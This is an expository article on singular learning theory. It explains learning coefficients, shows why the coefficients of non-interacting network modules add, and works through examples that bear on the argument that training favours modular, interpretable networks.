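# Weakly coupled parts of a neural network and the parameter directions they leave free

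## What learning coefficients measure and where the argument came from

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over some twenty years. Neural networks are models of this kind. A network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing several of them in the right combination can often leave the output unchanged. Researchers call this degeneracy. Watanabe found a way to measure it, and proved that one idealised form of learning, Bayesian inference, settles on the most degenerate solutions among those that fit the data equally well.

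*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that if learning favours degeneracy, training should tend to produce networks made of weakly coupled parts. If two parts of a network barely interact, a change inside one that doesn't affect its output stays harmless whatever happens in the other, so the degeneracy of the two parts adds up. If the parts depend on each other, a harmless change in one can spoil a harmless change in the other, and the total may be smaller. Networks made of weakly coupled parts should therefore tend to be more degenerate.

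The question matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs by studying its weights and activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). Researchers in that field would like to study a network one piece at a time, but the pieces they find often have no clear boundary. The argument gives them a reason to expect separable pieces, and perhaps a way to look for them. More generally, if learning favours degenerate solutions, each source of degeneracy suggests a hypothesis about what sort of internal structure training selects.

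### Free directions and volume

The loss measures how badly a network does on its data, and training changes the parameters to lower it. A free direction is a way to change one or more parameters without changing the loss. Some free directions come with the architecture. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each attention head contains two matrices that affect the output only through their product, so rescaling one and undoing the change in the other leaves the output the same. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who works on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, told Filan that these generic symmetries are the boring part. The interesting free directions differ from one solution to another because they reflect how each solution does its task.

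Counting free directions one by one soon runs into trouble. Some are only nearly free, and some stop being free once the parameters have moved along another. Watanabe's approach measures volume. Fix a loss tolerance ε, the amount by which the loss may exceed its minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings within that tolerance. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that governs the shrinking:

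V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Models with a single parameter w between −1 and 1 show how the exponent behaves.

| Loss | Values of w with loss below ε | V(ε) | λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 (w is unused) | all of them | 2 | 0 | 0 |

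If the tolerance on the loss becomes 10,000 times stricter, the range of allowed parameter values shrinks by a factor of 100 for w², by a factor of 10 for w⁴, and not at all for the unused parameter. A lower learning coefficient λ means that more of the parameter space near the minimum stays within the tolerance, so the minimum is more degenerate.

With several parameters, suppose the loss is a sum of k squares, one for each parameter that matters. The same calculation then shows that V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. Murfet's example has ten parameters and a loss made of eight squares, so two parameters are free and λ is 4. Doubling λ gives the number of parameters that matter, so Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ the effective parameter count. It need not be a whole number, as the quartic row of the table shows. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, does not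 always give this count. The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at w = 0, which suggests that w does not matter, but the effective parameter count is 1/2.

The multiplicity m matters when free directions cross. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes and positive elsewhere. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 4ε^(1/2)·(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The logarithm makes the region slightly larger than λ alone would suggest, which matters mainly for breaking ties between solutions with equal λ.

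A real loss landscape has many solutions with different amounts of degeneracy. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore restricted the volume to a small ball around one solution w*, which must have the lowest loss in that ball. The exponent is then the local learning coefficient of w*. They proved that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, unlike older measures of flatness built on the Hessian.

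A solution with a low coefficient is easy for a particular architecture to represent, but it may not be simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model whose output is w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient λ is 1/16 for the lookup table and 1/2 for the identity, so this model is biased toward the more complicated function. They regard the example as contrived and suspect that real networks behave better.

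### Measuring behaviour instead of score

The training loss is an awkward basis for such a count when the aim is to understand a particular network. Two networks can have the same average loss but compute different functions, with one doing better on some inputs and worse on others. The low-loss region around a network may therefore include networks that behave differently from it. The local coefficient also requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, and engineers often stop training before reaching one.

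Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the training loss with what they call the behavioural loss, which compares a network with a fixed reference network:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

The sum runs over n inputs x. Here θ* denotes the parameters of the reference network, θ any other parameter setting, and f the resulting output. This loss is used only for counting, not for training. It is zero at θ* by construction, wherever training stopped, and any other setting with zero loss must give the same output as the reference network on every input in the dataset. The squared difference is used for convenience, and for language models they suggest a measure of distance between probability distributions instead. Because a network that hasn't finished training also has some noise, they keep ε at a chosen finite size, whereas the standard definition takes it to zero.

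Replacing the training loss with the behavioural loss leaves a gap in the argument, because Watanabe's theorems about which solutions learning favours concern the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that the behavioural coefficient can never be lower than the training coefficient, since matching every output is a stricter condition than matching an average score. If that held generally, a low behavioural coefficient would guarantee a low training coefficient. It does hold for a network that fits its data perfectly under squared error, because the two losses are then the same, but it can fail when the fit is imperfect. For example, suppose a model outputs w² on every input and the target is −1. Near its minimum at w = 0, the training loss (w² + 1)² rises like 2w², which gives λ = 1/2, while the behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4.

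### Why Bayesian learning favours a low coefficient

A Bayesian learner does not pick one parameter setting. It starts with a probability for every setting and multiplies each by how well that setting predicts the data, so that after n data points a setting with average loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL). The total weight of the neighbourhood of a solution w* decides how much the learner relies on that solution. Minus the logarithm of this weight is the free energy F, and Watanabe's formula, in the local version of Lau and colleagues, reads

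F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

A neighbourhood with lower free energy receives more weight. The formula follows from the volume law. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n receive almost no weight, so the neighbourhood contributes roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) shrinks like n^(−λ).

With a million data points, if two solutions have equal loss but their learning coefficients differ by 5, equivalent to ten effective parameters, the more degenerate solution has 10³⁰ times the weight, ignoring constants. But the formula multiplies the loss by n, so the other solution has more weight once its loss is lower by about 0.00007. Degeneracy therefore matters mainly between solutions with nearly equal loss, and it can do little to favor a modular network that performs even slightly worse.

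The same coefficient governs how well the learner predicts new data. If the model can represent the process that generated the data, the learner's expected error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by λ/n. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents this as the theory's version of the idea that learning prefers simple solutions, with λ in place of the number of parameters.

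### The step to gradient descent

Full Bayesian inference is infeasible for large networks, so engineers train them by stochastic gradient descent. They repeatedly compute the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data and move the parameters a short step downhill. It is a further assumption that this procedure also favours a low λ. Lau and colleagues note that this has been rigorously proved only for Bayesian inference, but they suspect it also holds for gradient descent. Murfet told Filan that extending the claim to gradient descent lacks a theoretical justification, and that one can only make the prediction and then check it.

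The usual argument connecting SGD to Bayesian learning treats the randomness of the batches as thermal noise in the parameters. Under certain conditions, SGD then visits each region of parameter space roughly in proportion to the weight a Bayesian learner would give it. The derivation in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes small batches and noise whose strength varies slowly across parameter space. The second assumption is doubtful near degenerate solutions. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* experimented with models of one or two parameters and found that the noise in them is proportional to the Hessian, so it shrinks fastest along the most degenerate directions.

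Whether training matched the Bayesian prediction depended on the loss landscape. In one experiment, the loss had a quadratic minimum and a quartic one, and nearly all of ten thousand runs ended up at the quartic minimum within 500 steps, as predicted. In another, the minima were quartic (λ = 1/4) and sextic (λ = 1/6). Runs that began near the quartic minimum never left it, although a Bayesian learner with enough data would move entirely to the sextic one.

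The two-parameter experiments used a line of solutions with a more degenerate point on it. Runs drifted to the point when the loss was quadratic across the line, but stayed where they were when it was quartic. The quartic result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the volume definition gives λ = 1/4 both at the point and along the rest of the line. The point differs only in its multiplicity, so the Bayesian preference for it is only logarithmic. The failure to leave the one-parameter quartic minimum disagrees more clearly with the Bayesian prediction.

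Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied an idealised gradient descent that starts at zero loss, with very small steps and noise of equal strength in every direction. The process wanders along the set of zero-loss solutions, and Larsson derived a candidate for how it moves there. In this candidate, the process drifts from less degenerate regions toward more degenerate ones, and the pull grows without bound as it approaches them. For the loss w₁⁴w₂², the candidate process starting on the line w₂ = 0 (λ = 1/2) wanders until it hits the line w₁ = 0 (λ = 1/4), and stays there. Larsson did not prove that the actual process converges to this candidate. The method also needs a smoother loss than networks with the common ReLU activation have. The case of noise proportional to the Hessian, the kind that caused the sticking, remains open.

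In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker worked closer to ordinary gradient descent and modelled its late phase as diffusion through a porous medium. They concluded that, for reasonable training settings, the diffusion's local steady state, if one exists, is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior adjusted for how accessible each region of parameter space is.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated λ and higher accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had reached zero. So the settings of gradient descent do influence how degenerate its solutions are. The experiment did not test whether gradient descent trades off degeneracy against loss at the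 Bayesian rate.

### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ require a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. Researchers estimate it by sampling:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) over samples w near w* − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Sampling starts at the trained network w* and proceeds by gradient descent, with random noise added at every step and a pull back toward w* that keeps the search local. The estimate comes from the average rise in loss over the samples. The noise raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ) for a quadratic direction, 1/(4nβ) for a quartic one and zero for an unused parameter, and multiplying by nβ gives the values in the table above. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) chooses β using a theorem Watanabe published in 2013, under which the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows.

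The theorem assumes accurate samples, which no one can guarantee near degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland's *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that the existing convergence proofs limit how steeply the loss may grow, and that even deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them) exceed this limit. In practice, though, Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the known λ of deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, a success that Hitchcock and Hoogland describe as still unexplained. Lau and colleagues also had to conjecture that the pull toward w* leaves the coefficient unchanged.

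Estimates for networks with nonlinearities are hard to check because there is little to compare them with. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, and that changes in the estimate are more trustworthy than its absolute size. It is safest to use the estimates to compare similar networks measured with the same settings. The method has changed little since then, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still relies on this kind of localised sampling.

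### From selection for modularity to the 2024 paper

The argument grew out of a project that first studied modularity and later turned to degeneracy. In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, set out to find a good measure of modularity and to learn which factors select for it in learned systems. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, mentored the team, and the project later continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the project's page, *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem here is a result about the structures that a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. That year the team, which included Lucius Bushnaq, used the Hessian to derive a connection between broad basins in the loss landscape and layers that carry few independent variables.

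The Hessian misses quartic directions and crossings, and λ accounts for both. Lau and colleagues defined the local coefficient and showed how to estimate it. In May 2024, Bushnaq and seven co-authors, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, restated the case for modularity in terms of λ. They call the argument heuristic and claim only that "*all else equal*, modularity is associated with a lower effective parameter count". A particular non-modular network may still have a lower coefficient than a modular one. They write that the argument would fail in practice if modularity raised the effective parameter count in some other way, or if real networks had no modular solutions with low loss.

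## Two modules that share nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues begin with a network made of two separate modules. A module is a set of activations and the weights that connect them. Module M₁ turns an input x₁ into an output using weights θ₁, and module M₂ turns an input x₂ into an output using weights θ₂. The network concatenates the two outputs. The cross-connections, which are the weights between activations in different modules, stay fixed at zero.

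The behavioural loss adds up the squared changes in the entries of the output, and every entry comes from one module. So

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂)

where L₁ is the loss from changes in M₁'s output and L₂ the loss from changes in M₂'s. The two inputs may be correlated or even identical, because L₁ is an average over the dataset in which x₂ and θ₂ never appear. Separate weights and separate outputs are enough.

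Bushnaq and colleagues state that the degrees of freedom of the two modules then add together, but they omit the calculation, which is only a few lines long.

### Why the coefficients add

Let V₁(ε) be the volume of the settings of θ₁ with L₁ ≤ ε, let V₂(ε) be the same for the other module, and let V(ε) be the volume of the joint settings with L₁ + L₂ ≤ ε. Neither loss can be negative, which has two consequences:

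- If L₁ and L₂ are each at most ε/2, their sum is at most ε.
- If their sum is at most ε, then L₁ and L₂ are each at most ε.

A region with a separate condition on each module is a product region, so its volume is one module's volume times the other's. This traps V(ε) between two products:

V₁(ε/2) · V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) · V₂(ε)

For example, for the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε. It lies between an inner square of area 2ε and an outer square of area 4ε.

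Now insert the volume law for each module, Vᵢ(ε) ≈ cᵢ · ε^λᵢ · (log 1/ε)^(mᵢ−1). The upper bound becomes

c₁c₂ · ε^(λ₁+λ₂) · (log 1/ε)^(m₁+m₂−2)

and, as ε shrinks, the lower bound approaches the same expression divided by 2^(λ₁+λ₂). A constant factor changes neither the power of ε nor the power of the logarithm. Therefore

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1

Local learning coefficients add in the same way, because they do not depend on the size or shape of the neighbourhood once it is small enough. Effective parameter counts equal 2λ, so they add too.

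The only facts about neural networks that the proof uses are that the losses are non-negative and that each module obeys the volume law. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) presents that law as a consequence of the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The law covers analytic losses, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Networks with ReLU activations fall outside this class, but the sum rule still holds for them if each module obeys the volume law.

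At a finite tolerance, which Bushnaq and colleagues prefer, the bounds determine the exponent only approximately. They differ by a factor of 2^(λ₁+λ₂), which is enormous for a large network, but the gap is modest on a logarithmic scale. At ε = 10⁻⁶, it corresponds to about 5% of λ.

Lin (2010) proved the same rule in a different way in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. The total Bayesian weight of a region is the integral of e^(−nL) over it. When L is a sum of terms, one per module, that share no parameters, this integral factors into one integral per module, so the modules' free energies add, and so do their coefficients.

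### A worked example

A network with three weights shows the rule at work. Its first output is abx₁, because the input x₁ passes through the weights a and b in turn. Its second output is c²x₂, because x₂ passes twice through the same weight c. In the reference network all three weights are zero. If each input has an average square of 1, the behavioural loss is

L = a²b² + c⁴

The term a²b² has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2, and c⁴ has λ = 1/4 and multiplicity 1. The network therefore has λ = 3/4 and multiplicity 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Its effective parameter count is 3/2, although it has three parameters. The Hessian at the origin can't be used to find these values, because every second derivative is zero there.

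With all three weights between −1 and 1, direct integration gives a volume close to 3.5 · ε^(3/4) · log(1/ε) for very small ε. This agrees with the two trapping bounds, which have the same form with constants of about 2.4 and 4.

### Independent statistical models

Watanabe's theorems concern models that assign probabilities to data. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence K, the average of log(q/p) over data from the true distribution q, where p is the probability under the model. Suppose that a model treats two observations as independent and gives each its own parameters, so that p = p₁(y₁|θ₁) · p₂(y₂|θ₂). If the observations really are independent, q is a product as well. The logarithm turns both products into sums:

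K = E[log(q₁/p₁)] + E[log(q₂/p₂)] = K₁(θ₁) + K₂(θ₂)

*Model averaging approaches to data subset selection* (2023) gives this additivity as a general property of the divergence. If the observations are dependent, K also contains a term for the dependence that the model ignores. That term does not involve the parameters, so it raises the minimum without changing the shape of the region around it.

Squared error is a special case. If a model adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to its output, the divergence is the squared distance between the true and predicted outputs divided by 2σ² (Graziani, 2026, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*).

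*Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) applies the sum rule to a standard model of test scores. The probability that a person answers a question correctly depends on a(t − b), where t is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question distinguishes higher from lower ability. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the paper fixes the first person's ability at zero.

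The simplest case has one person, k questions and a true probability of 1/2 for every answer. Near the point where all parameters are zero, the divergence behaves like the sum of a²b² over the questions. Each question has its own two parameters, so λ = k/2 and the multiplicity is k + 1. With many modules, the multiplicity can change the free energy substantially, as well as break ties between models with the same λ. With a million observations, each question adds about 6.9 to the free energy through λ and subtracts about 2.6 through the multiplicity, ignoring constants.

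With a second person, the split no longer holds, because that person's ability appears in the term for every question. Suzuki and colleagues found that λ remains k/2 but the multiplicity falls to 1.

The λs of two modules can sometimes be added even when the modules share a parameter. Lin proved that two losses have the same λ and the same multiplicity if each stays within a constant multiple of the other, so the loss only needs to match a sum of separate losses up to constant factors. Suppose everyone has the same ability and at least one question is informative, meaning its true a is not zero. Any change in the abilities already raises the loss on the informative question, and the uninformative questions add at most a comparable amount. Suzuki and colleagues could therefore drop the shared terms and add up what remained.

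Their formulas give the following for ten questions and five people of equal ability:

| Questions | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|
| 4 informative ones, together with the abilities | 4 |
| 3 with a = 0 and a difficulty different from the common ability | 3/2 |
| 3 with a = 0 and a difficulty equal to the common ability | 3/2 |
| Total | 7 |

The effective parameter count is 14, out of 24 parameters. The Fisher information matrix, the statistical counterpart of the Hessian, has rank 11. Its rank does not count the last three questions, whose losses have the crossed form a²b².

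### Free directions that block each other

Within one module, moving along one free direction can stop another from being free. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with w₁²w₂², the cross-shaped loss from earlier. Either weight can change freely while the other stays at zero, but changing both raises the loss. The effective parameter count is therefore 1, whereas it would be 0 if both weights could change freely together, since the loss would then be zero everywhere.

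The effective parameter count can also lie in between. In the loss w₁²w₂⁴, either weight can again change freely while the other stays at zero, but the two cannot change freely together. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ is 1/4 and the count is 1/2. Most of this area is a strip around the line w₂ = 0, where the loss rises only with the fourth power of w₂.

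Graziani considers a very small network with this loss. Its single unit multiplies its input by a, raises the result to the power r and multiplies that by b. When the target is zero, λ is 1/(2r), so a unit that squares its input has λ = 1/4. For any other target the unit can match, λ is 1/2.

If the loss is a product L₁(θ₁) · L₂(θ₂), with separate parameters in the two factors, then its coefficient λ is the smaller of the factors' coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, and its multiplicity is that of the factor with the smaller coefficient. If the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add. For w₁²w₂⁴ the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. For w₁²w₂² both are 1/2, so λ is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 1 + 1 = 2.

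Lin's proof uses another description of λ, as the smallest z for which the integral of L^(−z) over the parameters is infinite. When L is a product of two factors with separate parameters, the integral is also a product of two integrals, so it becomes infinite as soon as either one does. Both rules are now standard tools, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the calculation rules for its own model.

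With two parameters, we can read these values off a drawing. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables, and the algorithm works from such a drawing. Each term of the loss is a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so w₁²w₂⁴ sits at (2, 4). The shaded region contains everything above and to the right of each point, plus whatever is needed to make the region convex. The diagonal from the origin first meets this region at some point (t, t), and in simple cases λ is 1/t. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), which gives 1/4. For w₁² + w₂⁴ it enters at (4/3, 4/3), which gives 3/4, in agreement with the sum rule.

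The drawing can give the wrong λ when parameters can cancel each other. For (w₁ + w₂)², it gives λ = 1, but the correct value is 1/2 because the loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters. The algorithm looks for changes of variable that remove such cancellations before it reads off λ.

### What the sum has to be compared with

The sum rule gives the coefficient of a network whose modules do not interact, but it does not show that this coefficient is low. Whether it is low depends on which other network it is compared with.

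| Loss | Free directions at the origin | λ | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | none | 1 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | none | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | each alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | each alone | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | both together | 0 | 0 |

Bushnaq and colleagues take the free directions as given and ask whether the parameters can move along all of them at once without raising the loss. Separating the modules then always does at least as well as leaving them connected, because the region of low loss is largest when moving along one free direction never blocks movement along another. In the table, this is the step from w₁²w₂² to 0.

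The comparison reverses if we fix the two losses and choose whether to add or multiply them. The product w₁²w₂² has a count of 1 and the sum w₁² + w₂² a count of 2. In general, the product's coefficient is the smaller of the two losses' coefficients, and the sum's coefficient is their total, so the product is always at least as degenerate as the sum. But the sum and the product represent different tasks, because the sum is zero only if both modules have zero loss, while the product is zero if either does.

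A fair test would compare a modular and a non-modular network that have the same architecture and compute the same function. The sum rule covers only the modular network, and it doesn't account for the constraint that the cross-connections stay at zero.

### Losses that do not split

Modules often share an output, and then the loss contains terms that mix their parameters. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) examines a network with one hidden layer of H units. In the version with one input and one output, each unit multiplies the input x by a weight b, applies tanh and multiplies the result by a weight a. The network adds up the results, and the target is zero.

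If every unit had an output of its own, the sum rule would apply. A single unit has a loss that behaves like a²b² near zero, so λ = 1/2, and 100 units would have λ = 50. For a single shared output, Watanabe gives an exact formula from earlier work:

λ = (H + s² + s) / (4s + 2), where s is the square root of H, rounded down

One unit gives 1/2, four units give 1, and 100 units give only 5.

The coefficient is so low because the contributions of units that share an output can cancel. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so the output is zero whenever the total coefficients of x, x³, x⁵ and so on are all zero. This gives one condition for each odd power instead of one for each unit, and small input weights make the higher powers negligible.

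A rough calculation recovers the 5:

1. Require all 100 input weights b to be no larger than ε^(1/40). This multiplies the volume by about ε^(100/40).
2. The coefficient of x^k is then at most about ε^(k/40). To keep the loss below ε it must be at most about ε^(1/2), which costs a further factor of ε^(1/2 − k/40) if k is below 20.
3. The ten odd numbers from 1 to 19 add up to 100, so their ten factors multiply to ε^(5 − 100/40).
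4. Multiplying by the factor from step 1 gives ε^5.

This shows that λ is at most 5, and the exact formula confirms that it is no lower.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a counting rule that covers many other activation functions. Each condition concerns a particular power, and the rule counts conditions from the lowest power up, as long as the sum of their powers does not exceed the number of input weights. With 100 input weights, the powers 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 add up to exactly 100. That makes ten conditions, so 2λ is at most 10. If the 100 units had separate outputs, the rule would apply to each unit separately and count one condition for its one input weight, giving 2λ = 100. Kurumadani's bound matches the coefficients already known for networks with a single input, but it can be too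 high for networks with several.

The network with separate outputs has to keep 100 outputs at zero and the other network only one, so the difference between 50 and 5 doesn't measure what a network loses by being modular.

Language models also link their outputs through their last step, a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Two modules that control different scores still share that sum. The log-probability of any outcome therefore contains the term log(S₁(θ₁) + S₂(θ₂)), where S₁ and S₂ are the two modules' contributions to the sum, and this term does not separate into a sum of one part for each module.

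Whether this changes λ depends on whether the modules can cancel each other's effects. Take three outcomes that are equally likely in the reference network. One module shifts the first score by a, another shifts the second score by b, and the third score is fixed. For small shifts, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is close to

(a² + b² − ab) / 9

The term −ab mixes the two modules. But a² + b² − ab lies between one half and three halves of a² + b², so by Lin's result on constant factors λ is 1, just as if the outputs were separate. With only the first two outcomes, the probabilities depend only on the difference a − b. Both modules can then raise their scores by the same amount without changing the probabilities, so λ drops to 1/2.

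Bushnaq and colleagues mention the mixed second derivatives in a footnote on other sources of degeneracy, and expect them to change little. They are right about the case with three outcomes but not the one with two. The parts of a transformer are less separate, because each attention head adds its result to a shared vector, from which the model computes every score. Two heads can therefore push the same score in opposite directions, much as the tanh units do.

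When the loss does not split, the coefficient λ of one part also depends on the rest of the network. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) showed this in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* for a common way of retraining large networks with less computation. Engineers freeze a weight matrix and train only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. The paper approximates the network as linear in this correction and finds that the correction's λ depends on the activations that reach the layer and on how strongly the network's output responds to the layer. If some corrections have no effect on the output, λ can differ from its value for the same two matrices in isolation.

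## A layer that carries few variables

Some of the degeneracy that the sum rule adds up across modules can arise within a single layer. Suppose a layer has 100 activations, but they vary in only 10 independent ways across the dataset. Most changes to the weights applied to those activations then do not affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues derive this from the second derivatives of the behavioural loss. They also find a weaker effect on the output side of the layer, and a separate source of free directions in ReLU units that switch on and off together.

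### Weight gradients

At the reference network θ*, where the output has not changed, the Hessian of the behavioural loss takes a simple form. For two weights θ_a and θ_b,

∂²L_B / ∂θ_a ∂θ_b = (2/n) Σ_x Σ_k (∂f_k(x)/∂θ_a) · (∂f_k(x)/∂θ_b)

where k runs over the entries of the output. This is a Gram matrix, a table of inner products between vectors. Each weight has one vector, its gradient, which lists how strongly a small change in that weight moves each output on each input. (Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which has no bearing on which directions are flat.) The Hessian is zero along a direction exactly when the matching combination of weight gradients is zero on every input.

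The layered structure of the network now comes in. A weight matrix W turns a layer's activations h(x) into p(x) = W h(x), the preactivations of the next layer, which are the values its units receive before they apply their nonlinearity. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight from activation j to unit i is a product:

∂f_k(x)/∂W_ij = J_ki(x) · h_j(x)

The entry J_ki of the Jacobian J measures how output k responds to a small change in preactivation i. Dependences among the weight gradients can therefore come from the activations or from the Jacobians.

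### Dependences among activations

Suppose there are numbers c_j, not all zero, such that Σ c_j h_j(x) = 0 for every x in the dataset. Adding t·c_j to the weight from each activation j to a unit in the next layer changes that unit's preactivation by t·Σ c_j h_j(x), which is zero for any t. This can be done separately for every unit, so each linear dependence frees one weight direction per unit of the next layer. For example, if two activations are always equal, increasing a unit's weight from one and decreasing its weight from the other by the same amount leaves its preactivation unchanged.

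Moving along one of these free directions leaves the others free, unlike with the two free directions in the loss w₁²w₂². Such a move doesn't change any preactivations, so the activations in later layers and the dependences among them also stay the same. We can therefore add up the numbers of free directions in different layers. The effective parameter count of the whole network falls by at least this total, even when every weight may vary, because the loss is zero on a flat region of that many dimensions and rises at most quadratically with distance from it.

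A dependence may hold on the dataset but fail on other inputs, where the free weights would then affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues answer that training often includes weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. The free weights don't affect the loss on the training data, so weight decay shrinks them, and the trained network largely ignores activation dimensions that did not vary on that data.

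Some dependences among activations hold on every possible input. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved a version of the result for a single ReLU unit. If the preceding layer's activations lie in a hyperplane whenever the unit is on, then under mild conditions a continuous family of incoming weights gives the unit the same output on every input. The activations don't have to lie in the hyperplane when the unit is off.

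Grigsby and colleagues also measured how common degeneracy is before training. For each of several small architectures, they drew 5,000 random parameter settings and estimated the rank of the weight gradients over many inputs. With 15 units per layer, 66% of depth-4 networks had the highest rank possible for their architecture, compared with only 5% of depth-6 networks. In some architectures, the common ranks were about one layer width apart. A dependence among activations would produce such a gap, since it frees one weight per unit of the next layer, but they leave the cause as an open question.

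### Dependences among Jacobians

On the output side, suppose there are numbers b_i such that Σ b_i J_ki(x) = 0 for every output k and every input x. If we pick an activation j and add t·b_i to its weight into each unit i, the preactivations change, but the output does not change to first order in t. Each activation that feeds the layer gives one such direction.

The Jacobian, however, describes the response at θ* only. Suppose a network's output is p₁ + p₂², where p₂ is zero on all the data. The Jacobian is (1, 0), so the output doesn't depend on p₂ to first order. But changing a weight into p₂ by t changes the output in proportion to t² and the loss in proportion to t⁴, so the direction is flat to second order but not free. If the output were p₁ alone, the Hessian would be identical, but the same direction would be free at any distance.

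A layer with 100 activations feeding 100 units shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the activations span 10 dimensions and the Jacobians span 5. After a rotation on each side, the 10,000 weight directions fall into three groups.

| Weight directions | Number | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| From the 90 unused activation dimensions to any unit | 90 × 100 = 9,000 | none |
| From the 10 used dimensions to the 95 dimensions with zero Jacobian | 10 × 95 = 950 | flat to second order |
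| From the 10 used dimensions to the 5 that the Jacobians span | 10 × 5 = 50 | may have curvature |

At most 50 directions have curvature, and there may be fewer if activations and Jacobians vary together across the data. For example, if each activation dimension only occurs with one particular Jacobian dimension, as few as 10 directions have curvature.

### What the rank of the Hessian reveals about λ

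If the loss is analytic, λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian. So if all 50 directions in the example have curvature and the network's other weights stay fixed, the effective parameter count is at least 50. It equals 50 only if the 950 flat directions can all vary together without raising the loss.

Graziani proved that, for networks with polynomial activations, λ is at most (d + r)/4, where r is the rank and d is the number of parameters that remain after discounting the architecture's own symmetries. The reasoning extends to other analytic networks. Along a flat direction the output has no first-order change, so the loss rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance moved, and the direction adds at most 1/2 to the effective parameter count. Setting aside the 9,000 free directions leaves d = 1,000 and r = 50, so λ is at most 262.5. The effective count is therefore between 50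 and 525, and the Hessian cannot narrow that range further.

Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, found the exact value for a class of models. Suppose that the effects of the d − r flat parameters first appear at order m, and that no combination of them cancels at that order or imitates the first-order effect of the curved parameters. Then

2λ = r + (d − r)/m

Each curved parameter counts as one and each flat parameter as 1/m. If the layer met these conditions, its effective count would be 525 for m = 2, about 367 for m = 3 and 145 for m = 10.

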